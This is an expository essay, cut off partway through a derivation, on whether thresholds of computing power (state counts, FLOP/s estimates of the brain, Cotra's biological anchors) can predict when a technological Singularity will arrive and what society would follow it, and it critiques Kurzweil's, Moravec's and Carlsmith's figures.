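# Whether a Threshold in Computing Power Tells Us What Future Will Follow

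## The claim, and what a count of computer states measures

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by machine intelligence. Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann remarked to a friend that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter on the rival definitions, quotes the remark. Some of those who expect such a break believe they can predict from computing power when it will come and roughly what will follow. In their view, a particular future is on its way once machines hold enough bits, perform enough operations a second, or do so cheaply enough. Others reply that no such number is enough to predict the future, because governments, companies and voters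 decide what to build, how soon and for whom.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. The function 1/x has one at zero, because it grows past every finite limit as x shrinks toward zero. Writers on the future use the word in at least three ways. For the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, it is a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, which he dates to about 2045. For the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", the event is a runaway process in which machines that surpass people at every intellectual task design still better machines. For Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term in the 1980s, it is a point beyond which people today cannot foresee events.

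In the book's *Epilogue*, Kurzweil writes that the Singularity reaches vast but finite levels of computation and memory. He bases its date on a calculation about computing power. Good's process, by contrast, starts whenever machines become good enough designers, however much computation that takes. If Vinge is right, nobody can say beforehand what kind of society will follow the Singularity.

### The claim in five steps

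Kurzweil's version is unusually complete. In an earlier written exchange with the philosopher Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he put the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps) and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. In the book, he predicted that supercomputers would have enough hardware to match a brain by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. Adequate software would exist by the mid-2020s, and by the end of that decade a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person. Machines would then improve their own design faster than unaided people could follow, until most of civilisation's intelligence was no longer biological. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

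Without its figures, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone chooses a number, an amount of computation that marks the threshold.
2. A trend in computing power gives the year in which machines will reach it.
3. Machines with that capacity acquire some ability, usually human-level intelligence.
4. Machines with the ability improve themselves or their successors, and progress speeds up without added human effort.
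5. A particular kind of society results.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The estimate for the brain may be badly wrong, or improvement in chips may slow. The hardware may arrive on time without the software to make it intelligent. Although More expected brain-level hardware by about 2030, he was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would immediately follow. Machines as able as a human engineer may find each improvement harder than the last. Even if a machine does everything its makers hoped, society may be slow to use it. As More pointed out, businesses had owned computers for decades before any effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when companies reorganised their work around them.

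Small doubts about each step of the argument add up. Someone who thinks each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true, if the steps before it are true, should put the chance that all five are true at 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

Transpolitica lists several of the same weaknesses in predicting a date from brain-equivalent hardware: miniaturisation has slowed, software breakthroughs follow no smooth curve, and technical progress needs a stable and supportive society. It adds that a single discovery, such as the advances in neural networks around 2012, can lead to far more progress than anyone expected, so a date forecast from hardware may be too late as well as too early.

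Kurzweil argues in defence that the steps are connected. He says that each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, that knowledge of the brain grows exponentially alongside hardware, and that two world wars and the Great Depression made little difference to the trend. He calls halting the process "essentially impossible". If he is right, the later steps deserve much better odds than 80 percent once the earlier ones have succeeded. More found the trend analysis compelling but would not accept "the mathematical inevitability" of the argument, because a technology can develop quickly and still spread slowly. The common cause Kurzweil describes explains why chips and brain scanners might improve together, but it supports the last steps less well because it gives little reason to expect one form of society over another. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* observes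 that the book largely ignores sociology, psychology and politics, though the reviewer treats this as a choice of scope, not a fault.

### States, storage and speed

The chosen number counts the possible states of a computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described digital computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite condition to another. His simplest example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second, so it has three positions and therefore three states. In a computer, a state is one complete configuration of the memory. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible configurations, so a memory of n bits has 2^n states.

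Turing measured machines by their storage capacity, which he defined as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. The three-state wheel has a capacity of log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The computer then working at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, so it had about 2^165,000 states, or about 10^50,000. For comparison, Turing described a clerk with a hundred sheets of paper, each with room for fifty lines of thirty digits. The clerk can fill them in 10^150,000 different ways, which is about the number of states of three Manchester machines combined. Using the logarithm also lets engineers add up a machine's memory part by part, because joining two machines multiplies their numbers of states but adds their capacities.

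Counting states exaggerates any difference in storage capacity. Turing gives a sample inventory of the Manchester machine: 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits each, and about 300 bits elsewhere. The total is 174,380 bits, compared with the 165,000 he uses on the same page. The two figures differ by less than 6 percent, but the corresponding numbers of states differ by a factor of roughly 10^2,800.

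A count of states also leaves out speed, because it includes every state a machine could be in and doesn't measure the work the machine does. A machine that had changed state a trillion times a second since the Big Bang would by now have passed through fewer than 10^30 states, a tiny fraction of even the Manchester machine's 10^50,000. Later forecasters therefore mostly count operations. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, so a total in FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Kurzweil's cps is roughly comparable to FLOP/s.

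Computing power can also be measured per dollar. Kurzweil recalls that in 1968 the most powerful computer in New England, an IBM 360 Model 91, had a million bytes of core memory (about 8 million bits), ran a million instructions a second and rented for $1,000 an hour, which works out to 3.6 million instructions per dollar. A forecaster can state a threshold in terms of storage, speed or price-performance, and machines may pass it on one measure decades before they pass it on another. For example, a government laboratory can own a machine as fast as some estimate of the brain long before a household can afford one.

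### Turing's forecast

Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

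A capacity of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes. The corresponding number of states is 2 raised to the power of a billion, or 10 to the power of about 301 million, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.301. Turing arrived at this capacity by taking the low end of the estimates of the brain's storage at the time and supposing that the higher kinds of thinking use only a small part of it. For comparison, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has a capacity of 2 × 10^9 bits. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

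Turing thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. They would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 billion, which is the same order of magnitude as the memory. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested building a machine with a simple, childlike program and then educating it.

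Turing's 10^9 was thus an allowance of storage for a program that nobody had written. He did not expect machines of that size to converse without one. He had explained in the same paper that digital computers are universal, meaning that one can mimic any discrete-state machine if it has enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program. It needs a new program for each machine it mimics.

Suppose two identical computers have 10^9 bits of memory each. An engineer loads a working program into one and fills the other with the results of a billion coin tosses. Both have the same capacity and the same number of possible states, but only the first does anything useful. The random contents are also far more typical. An n-bit memory has 2^n configurations, but there are fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions at least eleven bits shorter than n bits. So fewer than one configuration in a thousand has enough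 pattern to be shortened by even eleven bits, and nearly all the rest look like noise.

A computer with a small memory can also behave in complex ways. Turing put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

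### How much a rock computes

The same gap is larger for ordinary matter. The blog post *Kurzweil and big numbers* (2005) gives the figures from "How Smart Is a Rock?", a passage in *The Singularity Is Near*: a one-kilogram rock holds at least 10^27 bits and changes state at least 10^42 times a second through electromagnetic interactions alone. Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and 2 × 10^26 for ten billion. If each change of state counted as a calculation, the rock would outdo one brain by a factor of 5 × 10^25 and all of humanity by 5 × 10^15, and rocks would have passed the threshold before there was life on Earth.

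The passage comes from Kurzweil's discussion of the physical limits of computing, where a later heading compares the computational efficiency of a rock with that of a human brain. He did not believe that rocks think. Still, given his numbers, a threshold has to refer to computation that someone, or natural selection, has organised to do something.

Setting a threshold for complexity instead of quantity does not help much. The physicist Stephen Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science that many ordinary physical processes, such as the motion of electrons in a piece of rock, are computationally as sophisticated as human thinking.

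In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock needs no special features to run a particular program. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1996), sets out the argument before attacking it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited list of states and a rule that fixes what follows each. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation keeps disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total condition twice, and each of the seven minutes has its own distinct group of conditions, s1 to s7. We can define the physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and the physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Over the seven minutes the rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we read a as A and b as B, the rock has run the automaton.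 The same relabelling works for any other automaton that takes no input, over any length of time. The American philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that his wall, under the right interpretation, would run the word processor WordStar.

Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. If every rock runs every program, then either rocks have minds or running the right program is not enough to have a mind. That result would be just as damaging to capacity thresholds, because there would be no difference between a machine with the software for intelligence and a boulder of the same capacity.

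Chalmers replied that to implement an automaton, a system must not only pass through the right sequence of states but also be set up to behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. If it were in state a, however it got there, it would have to go on to b, and the same must hold for transitions that never came up during the seven minutes. If the rock had been jostled differently at 12:03, nothing guarantees that it would have entered the correct next state. Putnam's labels reproduce a single run of the automaton and leave out the rest of its structure.

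He then looked for the smallest repair to Putnam's argument. A rock passes the stricter test for every automaton without input if it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Chalmers concluded that automata without input are too trivial to describe a mind. Adding inputs and outputs makes the test harder to pass, but a simple device can still count as implementing a complex program. For example, a device that always prints zero, if given a dial and a record of all its inputs, implements a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints zero regardless of the result.

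Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have internal parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, each in its own region of the machine, and the next value of each component depends on the present values of the others and on the input. A relabelling trick can still satisfy this definition, but only in an object that grows exponentially. With three components, the object would be 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) times larger after a hundred steps, so no actual rock qualifies. Chalmers admitted that his definition still lets in these enormous systems, and that his rule about separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

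The requirement of separate parts matters most for interpreting a state count. Three on-off switches have eight states, as does a wheel with eight positions, so Turing's logarithm gives both a capacity of 3 bits. Chalmers's test distinguishes them because only the switches can vary independently. The number of states does not show what he calls causal organisation, the pattern in which parts act on one another.

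The computer scientist Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objected to the appeal to what would have happened. He defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time any open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers had already granted Putnam roughly that much. Whether a trace could be enough for conscious experience is a hard question, which Chalmers acknowledged needed separate treatment. Forecasts about computing capacity, however, concern ability, and there what would have happened plainly matters, because an able machine must give good answers to questions that nobody has yet asked it.

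In a forum note, *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, Petroncini points out that engineers fix which voltages in a processor stand for 0 and 1 before any program runs. In Putnam's construction, one must already know the computation to work out the labels. So a rock read in this way cannot give anyone an answer they did not already have, even with 10^42 changes of state a second.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions, and evidence

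Much of the dispute over thresholds concerns three relations between a capacity and an ability. A capacity is necessary for an ability if no machine can have the ability without it, and sufficient if every machine with the capacity has the ability. It is evidence for the ability if reaching it makes the ability more probable, that is, if P(ability | capacity) > P(ability | no capacity).

The rock and the memory full of coin tosses show that no raw count is sufficient. They do not show that a count is unnecessary, since a program that needs 10^9 bits of working space will not run in 165,000. But that requirement depends on the method, and a programmer can lower it by finding a method that uses less memory. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, which is a guess at the most that would be necessary. He never said that fewer would be insufficient, and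 he remarked that a capacity of 10^7 bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950.

Kurzweil calls brain size and computer capacity enabling factors, and writes that neither is "the sole determinant of intelligence". He argues separately that brain scanning is improving exponentially and will let engineers copy the brain's methods in software before 2030. Since he already accepts that software matters, a critic needs to show that it will not arrive on his schedule. A defender who cites only the falling price of computation supports his date for the hardware but gives no reason to expect the software.

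The strength of the evidence depends on how the capacity came about. If a company buys a computer with 10^27 bits of memory, our forecasts should change a good deal, because companies seldom spend that much without a program in mind. A rock may also contain 10^27 bits, but rocks always have, so learning this should not change anyone's forecast.

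## How the threshold numbers are derived

Most forecasters take their threshold from the human brain, because it is the one system known to have human-level intelligence. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. They do not add and multiply real numbers, so nobody can measure a brain's speed in FLOP/s directly. A forecaster has to decide how much arithmetic to count for each spike that crosses a synapse. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists some of the difficulties: the exact timing of a signal and the chemicals around the neuron can matter, and chance affects how a neuron behaves.

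### Counting neurons

The simplest method is to count parts. Good (1962) used it to estimate what an intelligent machine would cost. He assumed that the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 10^10 neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals, for a total of 10^12 dendrites. He added that future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron, so his cost estimate might be too high. If one component could do the work of a million dendrites by handling them in turn, the machine would need only 10^6 components. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) cited an already published argument that people would build an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades.

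To turn a number of branches into a speed, a forecaster also has to know how often each branch carries a signal and how much calculation the signal represents. In 1974, the roboticist Hans Moravec directly compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). The computers that AI researchers used then ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second, so his colleagues thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

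### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec later found a method that avoids putting a price on a neuron. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion in an image, and robot vision programs do much the same job. An engineer can therefore measure how many computer instructions match a known piece of nervous tissue and multiply up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

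1. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second, or 10^7 detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^5 × 10^9 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

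In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started from the same retina and arrived at 10^13. He scaled up by the number of neurons there, but later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying by that ratio would give 10^12, a hundredth of the figure he got from volume. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per neuron or per gram as the retina.

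Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain against chess. A general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS, or about one-thirtieth of that, to examine moves as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the two about equal, as their games suggested. The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency. If it were one in three thousand, the same match would imply a brain a hundred times as powerful as he estimated.

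Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of 10^11 neurons. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He estimated memory separately, at one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. The total of 10^14 bytes is one byte for each instruction per second, the same ratio he found in ordinary computers.

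### Kurzweil's figures for one brain

Kurzweil gives two figures in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The larger is the cost of simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and every connection:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 cps.

The smaller figure, 10^16 cps, is for functional simulation, in which a program does what each region of the brain does without copying its cells. Kurzweil bases his forecasts on this figure. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports his reason, which is that working models of brain regions need far less computation than a count of their components would suggest. The first three factors in the formula also happen to multiply to 10^16, so his two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, the number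 of calculations he allows for each transaction.

Other people put different numbers into the same formula. In a passage from his book *Beyond AI* that the Foresight Institute published, J. Storrs Hall multiplied up to 10^11 neurons by up to 10^4 connections and up to 100 firings a second, and got 10^17. He cut this to 10^16 because each factor was a maximum and the brain does not run at full capacity. His result matches Kurzweil's because he assumed ten times as many connections and then divided by ten. Hall also noted that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, kept insisting that computers were already fast enough. He gave that view a value of 10^11, the speed of a top personal computer at the time.

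### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith (2020) reviewed such estimates at length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He found values from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains a middle value of 10^15 FLOP/s as the product of about 10^15 synapses, about one spike per second at each synapse, and about one FLOP per spike. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave it less weight because researchers do not know exactly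 what the visual cortex does, and because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

His limit method starts from the brain's energy use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that uses about 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, however it works. Carlsmith thought the required computation was unlikely to exceed the bounds this method suggests, though he did not consider the argument conclusive. He only briefly discussed the communication method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

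Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. Both statements assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. Neither is an estimate of the minimum, because the most efficient program for a task need not work as the brain does. He also assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, but in practice they often don't. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated the brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

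The evidence for these estimates is thin, as Carlsmith emphasised. He warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. With so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start from a simple model of the neuron and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full biology and want evidence before leaving anything out.

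Later writers have not settled on a number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a unit of measurement, accurate to within a factor of ten, and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s in one calculation and 6.24 × 10^18 in another. Some papers also make errors when they copy earlier estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reports Carlsmith's range as 10^15 to 10^21, but he thought the first amount was probably enough and the second almost certainly enough. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives Moravec's estimate as 100 MIPS, a millionth of his actual figure.

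### Running a mind and training one

All of these brain estimates are speeds, and they apply to a computer that already has a suitable program and only has to run it. Engineers now produce such programs by training a neural network, which means running it on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. The computation needed for training is a total, measured in FLOP. A slow computer can do the same training as a fast one if it has longer, so a speed alone does not show whether training is possible. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

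Training a model usually takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises images. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Moravec anticipated this difference in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones the robots would carry, and then copy the finished program into each robot, so that the training was done only once.

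A threshold for training also addresses part of the software problem, because training, in Carlsmith's words, turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Kurzweil had to argue separately that the software would arrive on time. A forecaster who knew how much computation it takes to train a capable program could include that amount in the threshold, but nobody knew it.

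### Cotra's anchors

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in computing, she treated computation as a key bottleneck. She compared training with several natural processes that might count as the training of a human mind. All her figures are for a developer using the methods of 2020.

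The lifetime anchor treats the computation a human brain performs while growing up as its training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. *Biological Anchors* gives the anchor this value, but Cotra's own median is about 10^28, ten thousand times higher. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a starting value of 10^27 and explains that even this seems low because devices that people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The calculation also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child is born with. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

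The neural network anchors start from the size of the model. Cotra assumed that an able model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the middle estimate for the brain, again to allow for less efficient engineering. At about ten FLOP per parameter, such a model has 10^15 parameters. She then estimated the compute needed to train it from measurements of how training compute grows with network size. The estimate also depends on the horizon, which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is under a second for playing a slot machine but may be ten years for founding a company. *Biological Anchors* considers horizons of minutes, hours and years, each needing about 1,000 times as much compute as the one before, and rounds the results to 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP. For the longest horizon, Cotra's own median is about 10^38, a hundred times the rounded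 figure.

The genome anchor uses the size of the human genome in place of the size of the brain. Cotra counted about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters in the genome. With a long horizon, the same rule for training compute gives about 10^33 FLOP. She reasoned that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and that human researchers might search in the same way. *Biological Anchors* objects that the genome of the Japanese canopy plant is about fifty times as large as ours, so a genome's length is a poor guide to what it can build. Testing each candidate genome would also mean growing a whole brain, and evolution had far more time for that than any laboratory has.

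For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since neurons appeared about 10^16 seconds ago. About 10^20 animals were alive at any moment, and they averaged about 10^5 FLOP/s each, roughly the rate of a tiny worm because worms are so numerous. The product is 10^16 × 10^20 × 10^5 = 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of this anchor and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

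In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It had the raw speed to run forty of Cotra's models at once. Training one at the lowest neural network figure, 10^30 FLOP, would have taken it 10^30 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^12 seconds, or nearly 80,000 years.

### From one brain to all of humanity

Kurzweil also uses the brain estimate to define the Singularity. He multiplies 10^16 cps by 10^10 people to get 10^26 cps for the human race, then compares this number with the computing hardware the world makes each year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs these steps from Kurzweil's book.

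Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, and the world to be spending at least $10^12 a year on computation by then. That is 10^9 times $1,000, so a year's production would be 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, equal to the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps, which would bring a year's production to 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps. This is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he places the Singularity at that point.

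AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, objects that Kurzweil's argument does not explain why the event should come at a billion times human capacity. Kurzweil needs to explain why machines that match all human brains together would not transform society in the early 2030s. He says only that the events of that decade will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts allows that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened.

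The arithmetic strengthens the objection, because the billion in this calculation is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion-dollar budget. If the world spent only $100 billion a year on the same computers, production would be a hundred million times human capacity when $1,000 bought 10^26 cps. Neither multiple is based on any fact about minds or societies. Going from parity with human capacity to a billion times that capacity also takes about thirty doublings, so a forecaster who chose parity as the threshold would predict a much earlier event from the same trend.

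AI Impacts also points out that the argument compares a flow with a stock. The capacity of all living brains is a total at one time, while Kurzweil's figure for machines is what factories add in a year. AI Impacts rightly considers the difference minor, since computers last only a few years. If production doubles every year, everything ever made adds up to less than twice the latest year's output, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. Correcting the mistake would therefore change the comparison by less than a factor of two, which hardly matters next to a factor of a billion.

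A more serious gap is in Kurzweil's argument that machine intelligence will be better than ours because machines are accurate and can work at peak capacity all the time. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages does not make a machine better overall. Without showing that machines are better overall, Kurzweil can conclude only that 10^26 cps of hardware matches humanity in calculations per second.

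### The estimates compared

| Author | Year | Quantity | Value | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Dendrites in the cortex | 10^12 | Neurons × branches per neuron |
| Moravec | 1974 | Speed to run a mind | 10^12 operations/s | Switching in brains and circuits |
| Moravec | 1988 | Speed to run a mind | 10^13 operations/s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons |
| Moravec | 1998 | Speed to run a mind | 10^14 instructions/s | Retina, scaled by volume |
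| Kurzweil | 2005 | Speed to run a mind | 10^16 cps | Functions of brain regions |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Speed to run a mind | 10^19 cps | Every neuron and connection |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Capacity of all humanity | 10^26 cps | 10^16 × 10^10 people |
| Kurzweil, as AI Impacts reconstructs him | 2005 | Yearly production at the Singularity | 10^35 cps | A billion times humanity |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Speed to run a mind | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | Mechanisms of the brain |
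| Cotra | 2020 | Total to train a model | 10^28 FLOP | A human lifetime |
| Cotra, as *Biological Anchors* rounds her | 2020 | Total to train a model | 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP | Neural network, short and medium horizons |
| Cotra, as *Biological Anchors* rounds her | 2020 | Total to train a model | 10^33 FLOP | Genome |
| Cotra | 2020 | Total to train a model | 10^38 FLOP | Neural network, long horizon |
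| Cotra | 2020 | Total to train a model | 10^41 FLOP | Evolution |

Estimates of the computing speed needed to run a mind range from 10^12 to 10^19 operations per second, a factor of ten million. They differ partly because researchers disagree about the brain and partly because they have different programs in mind. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is for imitating groups of neurons, while Kurzweil's 10^19 is for simulating every connection. Both could be correct, since different methods require different speeds.

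Even within one approach, the estimates vary widely. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers about thirteen doublings of computing power, and Cotra's medians, from 10^28 to 10^41, cover about forty-three. *Biological Anchors* starts the range at 10^24 and includes an imagined pessimist's objection that a gap of seventeen orders of magnitude barely constrains our expectations.

Cotra responded to the spread by giving each anchor a weight. She gave 20, 30 and 15 percent to neural networks with short, medium and long horizons, 10 percent each to the genome and evolution, and 5 percent to the lifetime. The remaining 10 percent was for the possibility that every anchor was too low. If each anchor were a single point, the chance of having enough compute would be roughly 25 percent at 10^30 FLOP, from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and 65 percent near 10^33 FLOP, where the genome and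 medium-horizon anchors are added. Because each anchor is a wide distribution, the chance rises gradually over many orders of magnitude, and no single amount marks the threshold. The weights are Cotra's judgement, and a forecaster who chose different ones would get different probabilities.

### A rough upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, defends such estimates in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful, because a wide range can rule out some timelines even if it is too wide to pinpoint a year. Carlsmith similarly argues that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough to match the brain than to show that it is necessary. One working example would show that the amount is enough, but nobody can show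 that it is necessary without ruling out every program that could do the same with less.

An upper bound of this sort helps show why a human-level program has not been built. Suppose 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to run one, and a laboratory owns a computer ten times as fast with memory to match. If the laboratory still has no such program, the computer's speed cannot be the reason. Its researchers lack the right software, or the computation and data to train it. The bound doesn't set an earliest or latest date for such a program, because a better method might need far less computing power, and researchers might never find a method that works.

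Cotra's evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, may be too low for the bound to hold, because it covers only the activity of nervous systems. Evolution certainly produced human intelligence, which makes this anchor seem the safest of Cotra's, but it did so on a planet where animals could find food, fight and die. A developer repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate some of that world too, and nobody knows how much detail would be enough.

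## How a number is turned into a date

To turn a threshold such as 10^16 or 10^26 cps into a date, a forecaster draws a curve of how much computing $1,000 will buy in each future year and finds where the curve crosses the threshold. The date depends heavily on the kind of curve. Some curves grow by the same percentage every year, others grow by a rising percentage, and a few become infinite on a specific day.

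### Three laws of growth

Kurzweil derives all three kinds in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He writes V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c1W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c2V, where c1 and c2 are constants. Together these give dW/dt = c1c2W, whose solution is W = W0e^(c1c2t). This is exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

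Kurzweil's data did not have a constant doubling time. By his reckoning, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by the time he wrote. He therefore added N, the resources that society puts into computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially too: N = c3e^(c4t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V, which gives dW/dt = c1c2c3e^(c4t)W. The solution is

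W = W0 exp((c1c2c3/c4) × e^(c4t)).

This growth is double exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Each doubling comes sooner than the last, but W is finite on every date.

Kurzweil reaches nearly the same curve by another route. He argues that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n log n, because each new member benefits everyone else, but by less and less. A term of this form gives dW/dt = W + W ln W. Kurzweil's solution is W = exp(e^t). The exact solution is W = exp(e^t − 1), which has the same shape but is smaller by a constant factor of about 2.7.

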